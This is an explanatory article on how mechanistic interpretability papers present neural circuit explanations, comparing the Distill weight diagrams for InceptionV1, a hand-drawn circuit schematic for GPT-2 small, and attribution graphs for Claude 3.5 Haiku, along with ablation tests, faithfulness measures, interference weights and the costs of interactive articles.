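# How published neural circuit explanations are presented: weight diagrams, circuit schematics and attribution graphs

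## What a published circuit explanation has to convey and leave out

A neural circuit explanation describes how part of a trained neural network produces a particular behaviour, such as detecting a curve in an image or choosing the next word of a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into components a person can understand, publish these explanations using diagrams, labels, prose and experimental results. A network does far more arithmetic to complete one short sentence than any diagram can show, so researchers have to choose what to leave out. Three formats stand out in work published since 2020: weight diagrams, which show the strengths of connections between neurons; circuit schematics, which use hand-drawn boxes and arrows; and attribution graphs, which trace the computation behind a single output.

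### From a sentence to a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples, and the finished network comes with no description of how it works.

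Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps as a running sum, in which every layer reads from a vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. Each token position has its own residual stream, which holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts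 the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Two sorts of layer alternate along the way. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer consists of neurons and works within one token position at a time: when it processes "Dallas", it has access only to the residual stream at "Dallas". An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position $i$, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{i,j}$ that determine how much it reads from position $i$ itself and from each earlier position $j$. It then forms the weighted sum

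$$r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head extracts from the residual stream at position $j$, and it writes a transformed copy of $r_i$ into the residual stream at position $i$. "Dallas" can affect the prediction after "is" only if some head, or a chain of heads, carries information from the one position towards the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of where a head reads is separable from the question of what it copies. Some published explanations account for the copying and leave the choice unexplained.

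### Features, circuits and ablation

To explain a network, researchers need units they can interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these units features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a network's activity that responds to a describable property of the input. It can be a single neuron, as with the neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one particular orientation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Later researchers therefore trained auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity in a much larger set of features, few of which are active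 at once. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that, according to its discoverers, produces a particular behaviour. Papers define the nodes and edges differently. Olah and colleagues use features as nodes and the weights between them as edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a coarser unit, the attention head, and counts any interaction between components as an edge. By 2025 the word "circuit" had so many uses that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them in a passage of its related-work section.

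The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour needs a test, because a wrong explanation can be as readable as a right one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this as the reason for its experiments, noting that explanations "might look plausible" without reflecting what the model computes. For example, an attention head may attend to exactly the word a human would look at, yet its output may have no effect on the answer. Olah and colleagues set an early standard by arguing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

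The most common test is ablation, or knockout. The experimenter replaces a component's output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the network as usual and observes how the behaviour changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that zero is arbitrary and not necessarily neutral. Wang and colleagues add that later components may rely on the average output as a fixed offset, and they found zero ablation noisy. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. For example, if the reference set were a thousand sentences like the Dallas one, each with a different city, a mean-ablated head that carries the city's name would still signal that there was a city, but not which one. Resample ablation instead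 inserts the component's output from a different input.

Experimenters can test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives, or whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the two results separately and also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. The two tests can give different results. If a model does the same job in two places, a diagram of only one will pass the sufficiency test, and only the necessity test will show that the diagram is incomplete.

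Altering a component can be more informative than removing it, since removal mostly shows that something breaks. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they labelled "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that answer, so the result is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state.

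### The size of the problem

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but has 144 attention heads, arranged in 12 layers of 12. Each head can read the output of every head in earlier layers, which makes 9,504 possible head-to-head connections, without counting MLP layers or distinguishing between token positions. The circuit published by Wang and colleagues, which picks the right one of two names to complete a sentence, has only 26 heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

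Explanations built from finer units have even more parts. Ameisen and colleagues had around a hundred active features per token position, and even a short prompt could produce millions of connections between them. Their software discards the least influential ones, but a pruned graph still often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Looking at 20,000 edges for one second each would take about five and a half hours. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports similar sizes. Selection there typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to 200 to 700, which is still several times more than a person can label in one sitting.

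### Compression and faithfulness

Compression reduces the model's full computation to the nodes, arrows and words shown to the reader. Faithfulness is how well these match what the model does. Faithfulness has no common scale, so readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing how it was measured.

Wang and colleagues score the whole model and the circuit on the same task and report the absolute gap between the scores, so a perfect circuit gets 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a ratio instead:

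$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average task score, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit gets 1. A faithfulness of 0.1 is therefore nearly perfect on the 2022 measure, where the full model scores 3.56, but very poor on the 2026 ratio. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues also test whether the intermediate steps are right, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. They perturb the original model and its more readable stand-in in the same way and compare the changes in later layers, because two networks can produce the same output through different steps, and comparing outputs alone would not reveal this.

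Even with the same measure, faithfulness scores can shift substantially with the method of ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) and Ameisen and colleagues both cite this 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues. Readers also need to know which object a score describes. Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs but not the simplified diagrams drawn from them, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that register that a prompt is a maths problem.

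"Completeness" is a trap of its own, since the word has two established meanings in this literature:

- The completeness criterion of 2022 holds if the circuit and the full model still perform alike after an experimenter removes the same parts, whichever they are, from both.
- The completeness score of 2025 is the share of inputs to an attribution graph's nodes, weighted by their influence on the output, that comes from features or input tokens and not from error nodes, which stand for activity that the readable stand-in fails to reproduce.

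The completeness criterion concerns how a circuit behaves when components are knocked out, while the completeness score measures how much of a graph is legible. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) follows the 2025 usage. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses "completeness" for the score that remains after the circuit itself is ablated, which is ideally 0.

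### Four ways to lose information

An author explaining a model's circuit can omit or merge parts, give them labels that describe them only roughly, and present a result from one prompt or task as if it held more widely.

Omissions are easy to make and hard for readers to notice. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their investigation, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task once all MLP layers after the first are knocked out. Attribution graphs include the MLP layers but take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues show what this can leave out, using a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that is active just after the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Error nodes, by contrast, mark where something is missing.

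Merging components into one box leaves out the differences between them. In one graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one box, called a supernode, because the prompt asks for an acronym and only the initial D matters there. That merger looks harmless, though they concede that manual grouping "likely loses information" in general. Schematics also lose such differences: one class in the 2022 circuit covers eight heads that show four distinguishable patterns of behaviour. Whether a merger misleads depends on the claim it supports, so no general rule can settle how large a box may be.

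A label can mislead even when the box holds a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues often describe features as "say X", meaning that the features promote the word X. To check this, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each candidate responded to only some of the contexts in which "during" comes next, so the label "say 'during'" is broader than any feature they found.

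Finally, a circuit explanation may cover only a narrow range of inputs. An attribution graph describes one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. A circuit for a whole task is based on many prompts, but those prompts often share a few templates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, finding one circuit per variant and testing it on the other variant in the pair. The circuits often fail. For the two-name task of Wang and colleagues, all three models had pairs in which neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. A single diagram for a task may therefore combine several mechanisms or describe only one of them.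 Weight diagrams have less of this problem because weights stay the same from input to input, but as Olah and colleagues admit, claims about such small circuits have a much narrower scope than claims about what a model does overall.

### Three formats, 2020 to 2025

- In March 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, opened the Circuits thread in the online journal Distill with *Zoom In*. Its articles, which appeared until 2021, display the weights between neurons of an image-recognition network next to pictures of what each neuron detects.
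- In 2022, Wang and colleagues, at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, published their account of GPT-2 small, with a schematic that sorts 26 attention heads into seven classes and links them with arrows.
- In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which sets out the method of attribution graphs, together with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and presents the results as supernode diagrams with a prose walkthrough.

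## Weight diagrams in the Distill Circuits articles

The Distill articles study InceptionV1, a network with around 10,000 distinct neurons. In their 2020 introduction, the thread's organisers considered that few enough for a group of people to work through neuron by neuron. Their main tool was the weight diagram. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares a network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are exact and complete but hard to follow until someone works out what each stored value represents. Researchers had often published pictures of first-layer weights, which connect directly to the colours of the image. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the Circuits project had read meaningful algorithms off the weights between hidden layers.

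### From one neuron to a small diagram

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes input from a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same neuron at every location in the image. Each weight therefore corresponds to one input neuron and one position in the window. If the window is 5×5, the weights from one input neuron form a 5×5 grid, which a figure can show as coloured squares. A neuron with 256 input neurons has 256 such grids, or 6,400 weights.

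Voss and colleagues reduce this to something readable in four steps:

1. Choose the neuron to explain. Their method doesn't cover this choice, which depends on what the researcher wants to know.
2. Rank the input neurons by the size of their weights and keep the largest.
3. Represent each neuron with a feature visualisation, an image that a computer synthesises by adjusting the pixels until the neuron responds strongly. Voss and colleagues describe these images as automatic variable names.
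4. Place the grids next to each other, a layout known as small multiples, so that the reader can compare them.

Keeping ten of the 256 grids in the example would leave 250 of the 6,400 weights, or about 4%.

A car-detecting neuron in mixed4c, one of InceptionV1's middle-to-late layers, shows why weight diagrams can be persuasive. Olah and colleagues found that its weights from window detectors are highest at the top of its field of view and its weights from wheel detectors are highest at the bottom. A reader who sees the two grids next to pictures of a car window and a wheel can understand, without any mathematics, that the neuron responds to windows above wheels.

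Voss and colleagues also show a car neuron as a mosaic. At each position in the window, they combine the weights from all the input neurons and synthesise one image that excites that combination. Images resembling car windows appear above images resembling wheels. Unlike a ranking, the mosaic doesn't drop the smaller weights at a position, but it blends everything there into one picture, so it can't separately show unrelated things that the position responds to.

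*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that showing only a few grids implicitly ignores every other connection into the supposed car feature. It also points out that the diagram explains this feature only in terms of windows and wheels in the previous layer, which need explaining themselves. Both points are fair. The diagram is good evidence that windows and wheels contribute in the expected places, but weaker evidence that nothing else important does.

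Labeling a neuron with a single picture can mislead readers when the neuron responds to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an arrangement known as superposition. Presumably this saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appear together. But if a weight diagram labeled one of these neurons with a dog's head, a strong connection to it from the car detector would look like a mistake.

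Curve detectors suit weight diagrams better. In InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, these neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Most of their input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. When Olah and colleagues plotted the 5×5 weights from an early curve detector to a full one in the same orientation, they found positive weights in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them. So at each point along the later neuron's arc, an early detector of a short curve running in the same direction excites it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same arc. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are stronger on the side where they agree better.

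The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation, and a grid of small multiples lets a reader check this for the whole family at once. Olah and colleagues call such a circuit equivariant, meaning that its members are transformed copies of one design, so a reader who understands one member can work out the others.

### Reducing many weights to a few factors

Keeping the largest weights works less well when many inputs matter about equally. Voss and colleagues then approximate all the weights with a small number of shared patterns, using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). For neuron $n$, window position $(x, y)$ and input neuron $c$, the approximation has the form

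$$W_n[x, y, c] \approx \sum_k S_{n,k}[x, y]\, F_k[c]$$

Each factor $F_k$ is a weighted group of input neurons, and the map $S_{n,k}$ shows where in the window that group excites or inhibits neuron $n$. For example, six neurons that each read a 5×5 window over 100 input neurons have 15,000 weights between them. Two factors need 200 numbers for the input groups and 300 for the maps, 500 in total.

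The main example is a family of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. This helps the network find object edges, particularly against a blurred background. Voss and colleagues factored the weights that connect six of these neurons to an earlier layer, conv2d2, and found that two factors account for much of the structure, one grouping high-frequency inputs and the other low-frequency inputs. The six neurons differ mainly in where the two groups are located in the receptive field.

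The article explains each factor by breaking it down further into five input neurons, shown as feature visualisations with their coefficients. The coefficients fall from 0.93 to 0.55 for the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 for the low-frequency factor. Neither list drops off sharply, so the sixth neuron may well matter nearly as much as the fifth.

A cruder version of the method compresses the inputs to three factors and displays them as red, green and blue. This doesn't show what the inputs represent, but it fits many neurons into one figure. It also showed that the last few layers of some image models have weights in horizontal bands, and a later article in the thread is about this pattern.

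Voss and colleagues list three drawbacks of factoring. A factor can be polysemantic or otherwise hard to understand. Factors also don't line up with the network's activation functions, because InceptionV1 sets negative totals to zero for individual neurons, not for groups of them. And each neuron has its own set of factors, so a researcher has to convert them back into neurons before fitting several diagrams together.

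### Expanded weights and a case where they cancel

A neuron can also depend on others two or more layers back, with no single weight between them. For these cases the Circuits authors calculate expanded weights. If one layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, where ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero, and the next computes $y = W_2 h$, then the expanded weights from $x$ to $y$ are the product

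$$W_{\text{exp}} = W_2 W_1$$

The product would be exact without the ReLU. In practice, Voss and colleagues replace each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and take gradients through the network, which gives the same kind of result without having to look up how the software stores the weights.

Expanded weights are more common in the thread than they may appear. InceptionV1 often passes a layer's output through a narrow bottleneck layer to reduce computation in the next step, and the bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, so the diagrams skip over them. Even the simple 5×5 curve grids are products of two sets of weights, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that these products ignore one ReLU.

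Expanding the weights can also reveal a simpler design. Neuron 208 in mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre, and its five strongest inputs are neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. It isn't obvious what these inputs compute together, but their expanded weights to the previous layer show that as a group they detect the absence of colour in the centre.

Voss and colleagues themselves report that the method fails on boundary detectors. A boundary detector such as neuron 345 in mixed3b responds to a change from fine texture to smoothness in either direction by combining high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. One is excited by high frequencies on the left and inhibited by them on the right, and the other does the reverse.

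A toy version with made-up weights shows what goes wrong. Let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of high-frequency texture on the left and right, each either 0 or 1. The two high-low detectors compute

$$H_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2L - 2R), \qquad H_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2R - 2L)$$

and the boundary detector adds them: $B = H_1 + H_2$. The expanded weight from $L$ to $B$ is $2 - 2 = 0$, and so is the one from $R$.

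| Texture on left ($L$) | Texture on right ($R$) | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | Real output $B$ | Output according to expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding texture on the left raises the output from 0 to 2 when the right side is smooth, and lowers it from 2 to 0 when the right side already has texture. The left input has a strong effect in both cases, but a diagram of expanded weights would show no connection. In InceptionV1, neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector, but that influence cancels out in the expanded weights between neuron 89 and the boundary detector.

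Voss and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. A researcher could calculate the largest excitatory effect one neuron can have on another, take the gradient on one particular image, or factor the gradients from many images to find the main cases. They leave all three for a future article. The attribution graphs of 2025 resemble the second option, because their edges hold only for a single prompt.

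None of this solves a more general problem, which is the long tail of small weights that follows the largest ones. The authors say that at some point it becomes impractical to look at them. They don't know how much of the explanation the tail contains, but they suspect it could be important, because a polysemantic neuron may carry part of a feature through many weak connections. Olah and colleagues similarly admit that they could not account for the curve detectors' many smaller weights.

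### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The Circuits researchers also tested the circuit that builds the curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* (2020), the first of three articles about this family of neurons, examines what the neurons respond to. It appeared when researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images at all. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines how the network builds the detectors.

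The Circuits researchers sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a philosophical study of such explanations, reports that they then drew a circuit schematic of how the families connect. In the schematic, Gabor filters, which detect small edges at a given angle, combine into rough lines. These form proper lines and early curves, which then form the full curve detectors.

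Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the thread in his Alignment Newsletter (2021), writes that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. He explains that it can be described briefly because each family consists of rotated copies of nearly the same neuron, which reduces the amount to understand about fifty-fold. That would leave the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

To test their explanation, Cammarata and colleagues started from a blank network and set its weights by hand to follow it. Shah reports that one of them did this without looking at the original weights. The team then showed the same synthetic curves to the handmade network and to InceptionV1 and compared the activity of the curve neurons. They report that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

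Building a network from the explanation is a strong test of it as an algorithm. A researcher can persuade himself of a wrong explanation of existing weights, but a network built from that explanation is unlikely to contain working curve detectors. The test could also have failed in many ways, because the artificial neurons had to respond at the right angles and curvatures.

It is weaker evidence that the diagram contains everything important in InceptionV1. Synthetic curves are clean, and Shah notes that the handmade version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. The researchers knew that the real circuit contains more than the simple story, and the article's credits mention Cammarata's study of how the shape neurons gradually take in more sophisticated texture and "cosmetic" neurons. The simplified story probably covers what makes the neurons detect curves and omits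 much of what makes them reliable on photographs.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a feature for upper-half curves in a vision transformer, a type of image model that doesn't use InceptionV1's stack of convolutions. It finds that line detectors combine into a curve detector, and that curve and line detectors then combine into a more complex detector. Building curves from lines is therefore probably not specific to InceptionV1.

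All this work concerned ten neurons out of about 10,000. Shah was impressed that anyone could understand 50,000 parameters well enough to rewrite them, but he added that large language models have billions.

### Why the format carried over poorly to language models

Weight analysis worked for some attention heads in small transformers. But apart from the problem of size, many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a picture or label for each one would not have been enough. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a replacement model, a copy of the model in which learned features replace the MLP neurons.

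Two features in different layers usually interact through the residual stream. Researchers can multiply what one feature writes by what the other reads to get a virtual weight, a single number that measures the first feature's direct effect on the second. Virtual weights resemble the expanded weights in the Distill articles. Ameisen and colleagues also call them global weights because they don't depend on the prompt. A list of the largest ones should work like a weight diagram, with labels in place of pictures.

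The lists contain many connections that make no sense. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so feature directions have to overlap. If directions were random in a space of 256 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them would be about 1/16, and the largest cosine among 4,096 random candidates would be around 0.2. A researcher who ranks the candidates and keeps the top few, as the Distill method recommends, may therefore select connections that are large only by chance. Ameisen and colleagues found that unprocessed global weights are often less interpretable than attribution graphs for this reason, though they did use global weights to explain how a model adds small numbers.

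Such connections are called interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines them as linear interactions between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. An interference weight can be large and have no useful influence, which is the opposite of the problem with boundary detectors, where the calculated weight was zero but the real influence was strong.

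#### Reweighting by co-activation

One remedy from 2025 uses the fact that two features can affect each other only in contexts where they both have a chance to act. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues saw that many virtual weights go unused over millions of tokens, because the two features are never active together. They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of co-activation. Their version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), can be written as

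$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. If the features never occur together, the score is zero however large the weight.

That correction also removes some real connections. If feature $i$ inhibits feature $j$ so strongly that $j$ is always silent when $i$ is active, the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero and TWERA hides the connection. TWERA also measures only the effect on the receiving feature, not on the model's output, so Turner and colleagues treat it as a proxy that relies on large internal effects reaching the output. Because it depends on which texts the researchers sampled, it is less general than a weight.

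#### Finding interference weights in a small model

Turner and colleagues wanted to identify specific interference weights and measure their effect. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features, and wrote out the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Every pair of endpoints then had its own weight, so the 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million.

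One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model correctly finishes with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. A diagram of the strongest connections from "IN" would still put this weight first.

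They scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error, or loss, when the experimenters ablate the weight. It's close to a direct measure of whether a weight is useful, but it takes a great deal of data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Effectiveness is cheaper and estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to output token $j$, it is

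$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Suppose that one weight has size 3 but points to a token whose probability is always about 0.0001, and another has size 1 and points to a token with a probability of 0.3. With $s = 1$, the scores are about 0.00045 and 0.105. The smaller weight scores more than 200 times higher, because a push towards a token with almost no chance of being chosen changes very little.

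On the model itself, the effectiveness of the "IN" to "utions" weight was about 1,000 times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation.

Raw weights were misleading for some features but not for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and these connections were among the helpful ones. For a feature that responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, the largest weights pointed to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness put those weights lower but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones. A reader who has only the weights can't tell whether the largest ones are misleading.

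Ranking a feature's inputs by weight can mislead even when the connections are real, as a feature for newlines in computer code shows. Its largest positive direct inputs come from token positions, which suggests that it detects a place in the text. But token positions also affect it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount that is at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The informative weights are mostly negative, so a diagram of the largest excitatory inputs would omit them. Newline and other whitespace tokens receive similar signals through attention from the surrounding code, and strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens stop the feature from activating on those tokens.

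#### How much remains after the clean-up

Many virtual weights do almost nothing. When Turner and colleagues discarded the least effective 70%, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of 3.38 nats. Discarding 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

The remainder is still far too large for a diagram. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half had a positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent of the sample did so with statistical confidence. The researchers also estimated that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million in a one-layer model. They caution that removing many weights at once could have effects their estimate doesn't include.

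Their measure improves on TWERA in several ways, such as following effects through to the output and, for some weights, recalculating the receiving feature with the weight removed, which lets it detect inhibition. Even so, they describe the two measures as "quite similar" and don't expect a sharper score to help much. They think the problem is the units, because a model that looks dense in terms of tokens and features might look sparse in terms of something else, such as languages or parts of speech. This is plausible, but nobody has yet found units that make even their small model readable as a whole.

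Voss and colleagues also suggested in 2021 that networks with few non-zero weights might eliminate the long tail. Researchers have since trained such transformers, and the resulting circuits are small enough to draw. But Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that these circuits can be unfaithful to the model's computation despite being small and easy to interpret.

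## Interactive articles as a publishing format

The Distill weight diagrams appeared on web pages, where an author can keep a figure simple and put the omitted detail behind a hover, a click or a link, which print doesn't allow. Distill was a volunteer-run machine learning journal that specialised in interactive articles. According to Distill (2021), its founders hoped that publishing these articles in a journal would persuade institutions to count them as real scientific publications.

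### Detail on hover, on click or behind a link

A printed figure that shows ten of a neuron's 256 input grids gives the reader no way to see the other 246. An interactive version could show the same ten and load the rest when the reader presses a button, an arrangement designers call details on demand. A sceptical reader could then check whether the eleventh grid looks any less important than the tenth.

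Conlen's doctoral dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), gives examples from mathematics. In one figure, readers drag a slider to see a theorem stated in more and more detail. In another, they click a symbol in an equation to find out what it stands for.

The Circuits thread puts at least one caveat in a footnote that opens when the reader hovers over its number. Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The footnote adds that parts of a dog's head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes that bypass both pathways. Readers who skip it see a simpler circuit than the one the researchers found.

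Links can let readers explore the model beyond what an article shows. The articles identify neurons by layer and number, such as mixed3b 342, so other researchers can look up the same ones. Many also link to OpenAI Microscope, a website with pictures of what activates individual neurons. *Visualizing Weights* comes with two code notebooks, each for a different popular programming library, so readers can apply its methods to neurons the article doesn't cover.

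An explorer without code is more restrictive, because it contains only what its authors included. For example, one of Conlen's own articles lets readers adjust a model of climate and the economy. The model couldn't run inside the web page, so his software ran it beforehand for 22 settings, and readers can choose only among those. Similarly, if an explorer lists a neuron's 50 strongest connections, readers can't use it to see the weaker ones that the authors left out.

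### Short articles in a shared thread

Distill thought the natural subject for a circuits paper was a single circuit or a small family of features, an unusually narrow scope for machine learning. It therefore collected short articles on one page, called a thread, and invited experts in neighbouring fields to add critical comments. Nine articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021. Because of this narrow scope, an article about ten curve detectors has room for evidence that a paper about the whole network would have to cut.

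Distill described its thread format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays, and said it might turn out to be terrible. The editors wanted early-stage research, and anyone could propose an article in an open Slack channel. Researchers already in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

The expert commentary is hard to find, since all nine entries on the thread's page are articles. Readers mostly learn about outsiders' influence on the work from the acknowledgements. For example, Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as orientation. They say his criticism made the work much stronger, but the article doesn't reproduce the exchange.

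Distill asked readers of each article to report mistakes on GitHub, a code-sharing website where it also published the source of its articles. The articles' licence allows anyone to reuse the diagrams with attribution.

The articles also state who did what, including who made the figures. In *Visualizing Weights*, Chris Olah wrote the text and designed the original figures, while Chelsea Voss moved the article into Distill's format, upgraded the diagrams and developed the figure that shows expanded weights cancelling out. Olah also wrote one of the two notebooks, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote the other. An ordinary author list would omit these details, although the choice of what to draw largely determines what readers learn about a circuit.

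### What the articles cost to make

In July 2021, three months after the last Circuits article, Distill announced a one-year hiatus that it might extend indefinitely. The editors reported burnout among the volunteers. For some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, writing and presentation on top of their regular jobs, which they compared to writing a short article of their own.

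The editors' roles also conflicted, because they coached authors for weeks and then had to accept or reject the result. Their help sometimes amounted to co-authorship, but an editor who became a co-author could no longer judge the article independently. Some people also accused Distill of promoting its own editors. This criticism applied to the Circuits thread too, since Olah and Nick Cammarata, two of its main authors, were among the four people who drafted the announcement. The editors replied that some overlap was natural because few people make interactive articles, and that they had still avoided publishing several of their own pieces.

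By then they had concluded that a journal was the wrong solution. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones remained unconvinced. They thought the main obstacle was the effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills that the articles require.

Conlen's figures suggest that interactive articles take a lot of effort to produce. He counted the lines of markup, the code that specifies a page's layout and behaviour, in an article about a statistical method. For a version that changes as the reader scrolls, 109 sentences needed 736 further lines, or almost seven per sentence. His software reduced this to 320 lines and produced four other formats from the same source. Funding is another obstacle because, according to Conlen, researchers don't receive grants to communicate their work.

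### How readers use the interactive parts

*Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), published in Distill, lists five advantages of the format, including reduced cognitive load and the chance to play with a system. It reviews about sixty interactive articles and research on learning, so it gives reasons to expect a benefit but doesn't measure one. In an interview with Storybench's *Behind the Scenes Interviews*, Fred Hohman claimed a "moderate boost" in how much readers retain, without giving a number. Conlen wrote a year later that there was little empirical evidence about whether such articles work.

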